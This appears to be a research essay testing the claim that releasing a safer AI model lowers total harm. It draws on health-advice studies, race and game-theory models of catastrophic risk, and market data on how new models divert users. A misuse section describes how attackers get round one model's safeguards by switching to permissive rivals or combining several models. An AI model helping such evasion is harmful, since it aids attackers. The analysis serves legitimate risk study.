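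Those chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But if part of the harm comes from misunderstandings that neither model prevents, tests without real users overstate the safer model's advantage. In the invented example, adding 5 units of harm per use to both models would raise h_new to 9, h_rival to 15 and the break-even share from 40 to 60 per cent.

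A developer also can't assume that h_new is low because it built a product with health in mind. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of it with 60 cases written by clinicians. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. For example, it told patients close to respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The cases were a deliberate stress test and the test included no rival product, so the result doesn't settle whether people would have been better off elsewhere.

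#### What new use replaces

Without a chatbot, the people who account for new use would have done something else that could also cause harm, such as searching the web, seeing a doctor or ignoring the problem. The calculation so far leaves out that harm. A fuller formula would subtract the share of new use multiplied by the harm per use of whatever it replaced. In the example with 30 per cent new use, the extra 120 units of harm disappear if the alternative to AI causes 4 units of harm per use, the same as the new model. If the alternative is worse than that, the release lowers total harm.

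Evidence on the alternative is mixed. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI models on cases that family doctors had sent to specialists. Following the models' advice risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while doing nothing risked it in 37 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the risks of AI advice have to be compared with those of the alternative. But a doctor had already judged that these patients needed a specialist's opinion, which makes doing nothing look worse than it would for people with everyday complaints.

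Bean and colleagues found no such advantage for chatbots over ordinary methods. Their control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as chatbot users and was better at naming a relevant condition.

The third alternative, seeing a doctor, worries people most. In a late 2025 survey reported in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 59 per cent of people who had recently asked AI about health did so to prepare for a doctor's visit, and 14 per cent had skipped a visit because of what it told them. Another 14 per cent had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit. The harm of the alternative is probably low for someone who skips a visit they could easily have made and high for someone who had no doctor to see.

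If AI advice is better than what it replaces, that is a good reason to release a model, even for a company with no rivals. A developer that relies on this reason accepts that its release brings new use and argues that the new use is good. This differs from the substitution claim, which is that the release only diverts use from rivals' models.

### Deliberate misuse

An average over all users says little about misuse, because the few people responsible choose their tools for the purpose.

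Suppose a rival's model gets 100 uses, one of which is an attack that does 500 units of harm, for an average of 5 units per use. A safer model then takes 40 of those uses, all from ordinary users. Multiplying 40 by the average suggests that the release avoided 200 units of harm, but the attacker still uses the rival's model and still does 500 units of harm. The rival's average also rises to 8.3, because the same harm is now spread over only 60 uses. The next company to compare itself with this rival would find it even riskier and would overstate its own contribution by more.

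The calculation should count attackers separately and leave out ordinary customers who switch. The release lowers misuse by the number of attackers who fail with the new model but would have succeeded with a rival's, and raises it by the number who succeed only because of the new model.

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for a company to match a weaker rival's safeguards: attackers know about the rival's risky model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining models. The same conditions help with this calculation because they apply equally to a new release that is no better protected than the models already on sale. If all three hold, the new model gives attackers nothing they did not already have. If some attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't easily use it, the new one may be their first real help.

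Awareness and ease of switching have the opposite effect when the release is better protected. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack. Without the release, all of them would use a rival's permissive model and half would succeed. After the release, 80 know that the rival's model is permissive and stay with it, and 40 of them succeed. The other 20 don't know this and try the new model because it is better known. Its safeguards stop 18, who give up, and the other two succeed. Successes fall from 50 to 42, a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than the release might achieve among ordinary users.

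The reduction exists only because 20 people did not know about the more permissive model and did not look for it. If the 18 who failed then tried the rival's model, 9 of them would succeed there, and the total would be 51. The release would then have made matters slightly worse by giving attackers a second chance. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A safer model does less to stop attackers who are better informed and more determined.

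Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know which models have dangerous capabilities, because developers may not publish this information. They think switching models is usually easy, but not always, especially when the risky model is open-weight. Running such a model takes suitable computers and some technical skill, and some people who are used to a chatbot would not manage it. A safer closed model can therefore do more good against unskilled attackers than against organised ones, provided that the other closed models they could turn to do not have much weaker safeguards. But if the new model's safeguards fail, it can add harm by helping people who would have found the open-weight model too difficult to use.

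Williams and colleagues doubt the remaining condition, that attackers gain nothing from using two models, because of an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). Their paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, reports that people can misuse a combination of models much more successfully than any one of them, even when the most capable model's safeguards work as intended.

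That finding weakens the idea that a well-protected model adds risk only when its own safeguards fail. If also having access to the new model raised the success rate of the 80 attackers who stayed with the rival's model from 50 to 60 per cent, they would have 8 more successes, which would cancel the whole saving from the 20 who were diverted. The size of the effect depends on which models attackers could already combine. Where several comparable models are on sale, one more probably adds little, unless it is clearly better than the others at something an attacker needs.

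Jones and colleagues used models that are now more than two years old and tested combinations of strong and weak models, not equally strong ones. Their result is therefore better evidence against a release that is ahead of its rivals than against one that only matches them. It still shows that testing a model in isolation can't establish how much it would help attackers.

Two kinds of release do well on this count. One is a model whose safeguards hold and which adds nothing useful to what attackers already have. It changes misuse very little, even if it attracts millions of people. The other is a well-protected model that replaces a permissive one altogether, for instance by drawing away so many customers that the rival developer withdraws its model. Attackers then have to stop using the permissive model. A safer release can't remove a permissive model this way if that model is open-weight.

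### What researchers have measured

Each developer knows how much people use its own models, and surveys such as KFF's show how many people use chatbots for a particular purpose. These surveys count people instead of conversations, so they give only a rough estimate of U.

Harm per use is much less certain. The medical studies counted errors in written answers or in decisions about imaginary patients, and none followed real users to see whether bad advice hurt them. The closest survey evidence is Raynes and Maese's finding that 11 per cent of recent users believed AI had given them unsafe health advice. Users may fail to recognise dangerous advice or mistake good advice for bad. Comparing rival models by harm to ordinary users outside medicine would require similar tests for each kind of harm, because the gaps between chatbots differ so much even between lung and dental problems.

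The diversion shares are easier to estimate because usage is recorded. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* summarises work by Andrey Fradkin and coauthors, who found that new models mostly take use from the same developer's older models or expand total use, and rarely take it from rivals. If that is typical, the hypothetical case with 10 per cent from the rival is more realistic than the one with 100 per cent, and h_old matters more than h_rival.

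Most of the numbers needed to calculate harm from misuse are missing. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Because they found so little data on harm that AI has caused, they use structured estimates from experts and are exploring whether AI models can supply estimates too. Their method compares attacks with AI against attacks without it. To test the substitution claim, experts would have to estimate how each of the four numbers changes when one more comparable model joins those already available. That difference is smaller and probably harder to judge. Companies' records of misuse can help, but they cover only attackers who were caught.

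Developers are in the best position to fill some of these gaps. They have conversations from both their old and new models, so they could have clinicians check samples from each and estimate h_old and h_new for real questions. But they can't see what the same people ask a rival's chatbot, which is the most important information for testing the substitution claim.

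## Models of how one more close competitor changes the risk

Risks such as an escaped model or stolen weights depend less on which product customers choose than on how many organisations can build powerful systems and how much they rush. Researchers have studied these two factors using simple probability and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

### Independent accidents

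Suppose each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is one minus the chance that none does. For two developers that is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, and for five it is about 4.9 per cent. The result is the same whether the five share the market equally or one of them has nearly all the users.

Better safeguards reduce the risk a newcomer adds, but they can't make it negative. If a third developer with a risk of only 0.1 per cent joins the first two, the total rises from 1.99 to 2.09 per cent. The strongest version of the substitution claim, that a release lowers total risk, therefore fails for accidents of this kind unless the newcomer makes its rivals safer. Cutting each rival's risk only slightly, from 1 to 0.95 per cent, would cancel the increase.

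Real developers use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. If half of each developer's 1 per cent risk came from a flaw they all shared, five developers would have a combined risk of about 3 per cent, instead of 4.9 per cent if their risks were independent. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the combined risk would stay at 1 per cent regardless of the number of developers.

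David Krueger's criticism of marginal risk starts from the same arithmetic. With three to ten frontier developers, depending on who is counting, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He doubts that a reduction of that size would make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. He adds that having more developers may make them compete harder and take more risks, which this calculation leaves out.

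### When the first arrival settles the outcome

The published reply to Krueger, which considers developers who each have an 80 per cent chance of building a deadly system, rejects the sum for another reason. It assumes that the first developer to reach a decisive level of capability settles the outcome for everyone, because a safe system would stop dangerous ones from arising later and an unsafe one would leave nobody able to try again.

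Total risk is then the chance that anyone gets there, multiplied by the chance that the first system is dangerous, which in the example is 90 per cent. With one developer, the total is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. A second developer adds 14.4 points, but a fourth adds only 0.6, because the total can never pass 90 per cent. The reply concludes that most of the danger came from having any developer at all. Krueger accepted that his analysis had been too naive and said it was more accurate for smaller risks. He is right, since if each developer had only a 1 per cent chance of getting there, the second would almost double the total.

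The assumption fits a system powerful enough to block its successors, but not the theft of model weights or a contained accident, which can happen to one company after another.

Where it does hold, a careful newcomer can lower total risk by taking first place from a more dangerous developer. With two equal rivals, one of which is certain to succeed, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster from either one's system, the total risk is 20 per cent. If a third developer enters whose system carries a 10 per cent chance, and all three are equally likely to be first, the total falls to the average of 20, 20 and 10, which is 16.7 per cent. This is the substitution claim applied to first place instead of customers.

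If the newcomer's arrival makes the two rivals hurry and each one's risk rises to 25 per cent, the average returns to 20 and the reduction is lost. Any larger rise leaves the world worse off than before. A smaller rise is enough to cancel the reduction when there are more rivals. With four at 20 per cent instead of two, the newcomer lowers the average only to 18, and a rise of 2.5 points in each rival's risk brings it back to 20.

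The example also assumes that somebody is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that each developer has only a 40 per cent chance of success. Two rivals then produce a total risk of 12.8 per cent, and adding the careful newcomer raises it to 13.1 per cent, even if nobody hurries, because the newcomer, though safer than its rivals, makes it more likely that someone builds the system.

### A race won by cutting corners

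Race models can be used to study how much a newcomer makes others hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

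Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures hostility, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ ≥ en.

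Extra teams raise the danger because each is less likely to be harmed by its own carelessness. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning will usually lose, so the precautions it skipped will rarely harm it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning natural differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from abandoning safety altogether.

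| Hostility (e) | What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | Its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Its own | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 23% | 32% | 45% |

In the model, hostility between teams always raises the risk of disaster, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case strong teams can be careful while weak ones gamble, and extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with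 five.

The case in which everyone's capability is public comes closest to a release. The leading team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is small, the runner-up could overtake by taking slightly fewer precautions, so the leader has to cut its own until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams. When hostility is 1, shrinking the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent.

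When a company that has quietly caught up with the leader releases its AI model, it adds no team to this race, but the leader learns that its lead is gone. This is the closest the race model comes to representing a comparable release, and the result is not encouraging. However, the race model can't represent a safer developer, because its teams differ in capability and not in how much they care about disasters. It therefore leaves out the main advantage that the substitution claim gives the new product.

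### Dangerous laggards

Catching up does not always make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two governments racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each government has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by one step each round. In every round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Only a government at level 3 can deploy without risk. Losing the race lowers a government's payoff by e and a disaster lowers it by 1. Because e is less than 1, both governments would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

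A government that has fallen behind deploys its cruder technology at full risk if hostility is high and that technology still has a decent chance of winning. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the government can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If hostility is moderate, or the government is too weak to win by taking that risk, it stays out of the race until it catches up, so catching up increases the danger.

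*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for the first pattern. People who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more readily, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game are a weak guide to how a company's board behaves, but the result suggests that position in a race affects people's choices in ways that their general appetite for risk would not explain.

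Commercial rivals presumably fear each other's success less than hostile governments do. If so, they are in the part of Stafford and colleagues' model where a laggard that catches up adds danger. The comparison is inexact because a company that falls behind may go bankrupt, which gives it a good reason to gamble. In their three-player version of the model, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader, but only when hostility and the laggard's ability are both intermediate.

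Their other main result is that making the most powerful version of a technology safer can raise total risk, because players who would have held back now think it is safe enough to use. This bears on the hope that a careful developer will spread its safety methods. In one of their examples, with low hostility, both players always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above 17 per cent the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both players to deploy. Once the players are using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the danger.

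### A careful competitor

The economic model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn comes closest to including a safer newcomer. Its firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of being first. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

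In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution makes its competitors slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry", a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, can improve outcomes in some environments. In theory, then, adding a competitor can lower the risk.

The benefit depends on rivals believing that the newcomer will stay slow. They can believe this of a government project because it doesn't need to win customers. A company that has to sell its products to pay for its next model would find it harder to make that promise believable, especially if its safety policy allows it to follow its rivals. So the result supports a newcomer that visibly declines to race, which is different from one that keeps up with the best models and protects them better.

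Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of an extra lab. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of a commercial prize but gives safety research less time to accumulate, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab.

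A lab accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the accumulated danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and derives the formula Nr + κ(N − 1)π for it. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent.

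| Labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, the total risk at a given pace is the same for any number of labs, so the rise from 53 to 81 per cent comes entirely from labs moving faster. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent for three labs is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the input is 25 per cent instead, racing still produces a 25 per cent risk, against 3.8 per cent under a common rule. If it is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed pace.

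Gan also models what happens if one of the three labs holds back alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A lab doing that little research has nearly left the race, so a third full-speed competitor adds roughly 18 percentage points of risk. If the lab instead uses 10 per cent of its computing power for research, the risk falls only to 68 per cent.

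The labs in this model all make the same safety effort, so a lab can be more careful only by being slower. When Gan raises the effort of all three from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, they race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set their speed. Stafford and colleagues found a similar response, in which people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk.

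### From an extra developer to an extra release

Nearly all of these models add a competitor, but an existing developer that releases another AI model doesn't change the number of competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release itself. Two firms each have a finished technology that may be unsafe. Each can deploy it immediately, or test it privately and decide in a second period whether to deploy it. Public use reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

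Competition can push both firms to release too early, especially when going first brings a bigger advantage or the two technologies are more alike. Similarity matters because a firm gains from being first only if its product survives, and similar products tend to survive together. But competition can also lead to too few early releases, since each firm would like the other to go first and reveal the dangers. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early, to releasing early too rarely, to a point where they wouldn't release early even if they acted together.

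The model gives some support to a company that releases second. If a rival's similar product has been in public use without disaster, that is evidence that the new one is safe too. But Choi and colleagues assume that users' experience reveals any danger within one period and that firms can undo a bad release, so their reasoning doesn't cover slow-acting flaws or open weights. The two firms in their model are also equally safe, and the follower doesn't win users by being more careful.

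The substitution claim needs a model that includes developers already in the market, products with different safeguards, and rivals that change their pace in response. None of these models includes all three. We can still ask which parts of a race model a comparable release would change.

One way another close competitor can change the risk is by changing the resources available to each developer. Sales pay for research and speed it up, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect on risk depends on how crowded the market is. With few competitors, extra money may leave more room for safety. This weakens the objection that any release that draws in investment must add risk.

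Another factor is the reward for being ahead, which Gan calls κ. When Gan halves κ, three labs spend only 8 per cent of their computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. When Gan doubles κ from its original value, the labs go at the maximum pace and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Gan suggests that κ is moderate when customers can easily switch to a later model. A steady supply of comparable products might therefore slow the race, because labs gain less from being first if a rival will match them within months. It might also push a leader that had felt secure to speed up, and we can't tell from theory alone which response is stronger.

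Copying could also reduce the reward for leading. In Gan's extreme case, all labs publish every capability finding immediately, so none can get ahead and they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. A release that rivals can partly copy is a much weaker version of this. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign competitors can read what others publish.

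### Expecting others to be reckless

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a developer can end up adding to the recklessness it expects if it counts its rivals' expected models in its baseline.

Two companies can together create a much larger risk than either attributes to its own release, even if both assess the risk correctly. In a hypothetical case, each company has an untested model. The chance of a disaster is zero if neither releases, 10 per cent if one does, and only 12 per cent if both do, because the models share most of their flaws. Each company expects the other to release, correctly calculates that its own release adds only two percentage points, and goes ahead, so the total risk is 12 per cent. If each had expected the other to wait, it would have calculated that its own release added ten points, which might have been enough to stop it.

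The same trap appears in several formal models. Choi and colleagues find conditions in which there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms wait and one where both rush, and they attribute the rush to fear of missing out. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

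*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic view furthest. It argues that a disaster harms the winner and the loser of the race alike, so its size cancels out when a developer compares going first with letting a rival go first. Even an enormous catastrophe would then deter nobody. Developers reason similarly when they say that rivals will release something just as dangerous anyway. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs slow down as the danger grows, because each lab's pace affects the total risk. The two models differ on whether a developer's restraint changes the chance of disaster or only who causes it.

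*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of developers that are level with each other. It models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the firms are tied, both pause while they are only a little past that point, and race if they are far beyond it. Under a further condition on how they discount future profits, endless racing is the only outcome. Gan, summarising the same work, adds that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Publicly releasing a comparable model would at least show both firms where they stand, which on this account should help them hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the same knowledge usually makes firms cut corners.

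## Market data on whether new models take users from rivals

Premise 3 of the substitution claim is that a new model's users would otherwise have used a riskier rival. Economists have begun to test this by comparing each model's usage records from before and after a release, and so far they have found little support for it.

### How economists infer diversion

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked the daily use of existing models and looked for a break in the trend when a new one arrived, a method called interrupted time-series analysis. They did not have the ideal test, an experiment that would give a new model to randomly chosen users, withhold it from others, and compare how much the two groups use rivals' models.

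Suppose a new model handles 100 units of use a day soon after release. If use of its developer's older model falls 70 units below its earlier trend and use of a rival's model falls 10 units below, the diversion ratio is 70 per cent for the older model and 10 per cent for the rival's. The other 20 units count as market expansion.

The method works only if nothing else disturbs the market around the time of the release and the release itself doesn't move users automatically. If a large app joins the marketplace in the week of the release, its traffic looks like demand that the new model created. If the marketplace retires the old model and sends its traffic to the new one, the result looks like strong substitution even though no user chose to switch.

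### Releases in 2024 and 2025

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one interface. It publishes how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model handles. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) studied 249 models there from January to April 2025. New models gained use quickly and levelled off within weeks, but they differed in which models they took use from. Demirer and colleagues extended this work to December 2025 and added records from Microsoft Azure, which rents models to firms.

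Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a new model taking users from its developer's own older model rather than from rivals. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at once and by nearly as much as the new model gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7, although many users stayed with the older model. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular models dropped steeply after GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in those years, so GPT-4o was also replacing its developer's own models.

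Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model below the frontier, grew without any visible loss to other models, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most extreme case was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which took a huge share of OpenRouter usage within a week of its launch in August 2025, partly because a popular coding app offered it free. Yet use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best coding model at the time, continued on its earlier trend.

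The data on Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret. As use of this frontier model grew, use of Claude 3.7 and of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped growing, possibly because Gemini diverted use from them. But neither rival's growth changed sharply on the release date, and Google had released a limited trial version about ten days earlier, which makes it less clear when a change should appear.

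None of these releases clearly drew most of its use from another developer's model. The Claude releases drew nearly all their use from older Claude models, so their effect on harm depended mainly on whether each new Claude was safer than the last. Grok Code Fast 1 seems to have brought mostly new use, so its effect depended on what programmers would have done without it, such as writing the code themselves.

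### How growth can hide diversion

These results are weaker evidence of market expansion than they look. Demirer and colleagues compared each new model with the five most popular ones over 20 days on either side of the launch, and judged the effect from the shape of the curves. If a new model reaches 10 units of use a day and takes all of it from rivals that together handle 200 units, in proportion to their use, the diversion ratio is 100 per cent. But each rival loses only 5 per cent of its use, which is easy to miss on a graph of daily use.

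Market growth makes diversion even harder to measure. In a later sample of OpenRouter's main models, weekly use tripled in six months. A new customer who picks the new model might otherwise have picked a rival's. The rival's use doesn't fall, because it never had that customer, so a before-and-after comparison counts the customer's use as added rather than diverted. The rival's growth might slow a little, but nobody can be sure how fast it would have grown without the release.

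Total use is another reason for doubt, because apart from Grok Code Fast 1, the releases that Demirer and colleagues plotted did little to change the upward trend in total tokens. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had brought in much new use, the total should have risen above its trend, and if it had taken much use from particular rivals, their use should have fallen. Neither change is obvious, and the simplest explanation is that one model's effect was small compared with the growth of the whole market.

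Developers' shares changed a great deal over longer periods. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's use in early 2025, Google had just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Part of this turnover must be diversion between developers, because some of the programmers who used Claude in February were presumably using another developer's model by December. But a falling share doesn't show how much use was diverted, since a developer's share can halve while its use goes up.

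Payment records give a clearer sign of diversion. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for more than 70,000 American businesses, counts how many of them pay each AI developer. According to Ramp's *anthropic beats openai*, the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April 2026, while the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points. The share paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 points. If every business that OpenAI lost went to Anthropic, diversion would account for about three-quarters of Anthropic's gain. The figures don't connect the change to any one release, and a firm that cancels a single subscription counts as much as one that moves all its software. Still, they suggest that developers take customers from each other over months, which a 20-day window can miss.

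### Price and the divide between open and closed models

If models with the same abilities were interchangeable, users would readily switch to the cheaper one. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each one per cent change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from open-weight models, which many companies host at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, so differences in model quality couldn't distort the result. The elasticity was −1.11, meaning a host charging 10 per cent less handled roughly 11 per cent more tokens.

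That is a weak response for essentially the same product. It may overstate how much users care about price, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests and takes price into account. Switching between models takes more effort than switching between hosts, so a rival's customers would presumably respond even less.

The estimate also gives a rough upper limit on how far price cuts expand total use. People switch hosts more easily than they start or stop using AI, so total use should respond less to price than one host's use does. A cheap new model would then bring in some new use, but a 10 per cent fall in prices across the market would raise total use by less than 11 per cent in the short run. Demirer and colleagues warn that the long-run response could be much larger, since firms take time to decide what to automate.

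The price gap between open-weight and closed models is a harder test of whether users treat models as interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet most use stayed with closed models. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share of tokens below 30 per cent throughout, but figures later in the paper show it rising from 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then falling back to 25 per cent by December.

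Firms have reasons to pass up such savings. Frank Nagle, whose research estimates that open models could save about $25 billion a year, told MIT Sloan that switching can be expensive, though he thinks some of firms' other worries are misconceptions. MIT FutureTech suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it seems, or that firms have built their applications around a particular model. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026) describes a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which users who find a good early fit with a model tend to stay. If this is common, a model released some months after an equally good rival will draw fewer of the rival's users than if it had been released first.

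For premise 3, this means that models with similar scores aren't necessarily substitutes. A 90% price cut did not lead most users to switch models, and there is no evidence that better safeguards, which most customers can't see, would lead more of them to switch.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at NYU Stern, measured substitution within and between open-weight and closed models over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices of individual models barely changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models, whose average prices did change. When a product's price rose, use of other products of the same type, open-weight or closed, responded about 15 times as strongly as use of products of the other type. The ratio stayed between 13 and 15 when Lisk changed which weeks were included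 and made the assumed market somewhat smaller.

Lisk doesn't report diversion ratios, but they can be calculated from the estimates. If the price of a closed product with a fifth of all closed-model use rose slightly, about 84 per cent of the use it lost would go to other closed products and 3 per cent to open-weight ones, while 13 per cent would leave the platform. These figures appear to support premise 3 much more strongly than the release studies do, but most of that apparent support comes from two of the model's assumptions.

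The first is the size of the outside option, or everything people might do instead of using these products on OpenRouter. Nobody observes this size, so Lisk assumed it was equal to all observed use combined. Halving the assumed size would lower the 13 per cent to about 7, and when Lisk doubled it, the estimates stopped making sense. The outside option also includes both people who give up on AI and people who buy the same model directly from its developer, who have very different effects on total risk.

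The second assumption is that people who leave a product switch to others of the same type in proportion to those products' popularity. The model therefore can't detect that Claude users prefer another Claude model, as the release studies found. Lisk's result is good evidence about diversion between open and closed models, but weak evidence about diversion between closed developers.

That line matters because the models with the weakest safeguards are often open-weight. If the riskier rival in premise 3 is an open-weight model, a closed model with stronger safeguards will take little of its use. A new open-weight model might take more, but users could remove its safeguards as easily as the rival's.

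The divide may have weakened since Lisk's sample ended. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports an even higher share among American businesses on the platform. The earlier figure of under 30 per cent for open-weight models is out of date.

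But the platform's total use nearly tripled over the same months, so the new figures don't show that users abandoned closed models. If use of Chinese open models went from 10 units out of 100 to 150 out of 300, use of all other models still grew from 90 to 150. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in July 2026, 6.1 per cent of businesses using AI paid for platforms that host open models. First-time buyers were still choosing American developers, but the heaviest spenders, whose use would matter most in a count of tokens, were putting more money into open models.

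### Using several models at once

Multihoming can make diversion easier as well as limit it, since someone who already pays for two chatbots can move work between them without paying more. Its effect on premise 3 depends on how people divide their work between models.

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90 per cent of their use on a single model, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting rather than relying on several models for different tasks.

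If so, a new model's first customers are mostly trying it out. A firm that sends a new model 5 per cent of its requests has diverted at most 5 per cent of its use from a riskier rival. Diversion becomes large only when the firm changes its main model, which shifts most of its use at once.

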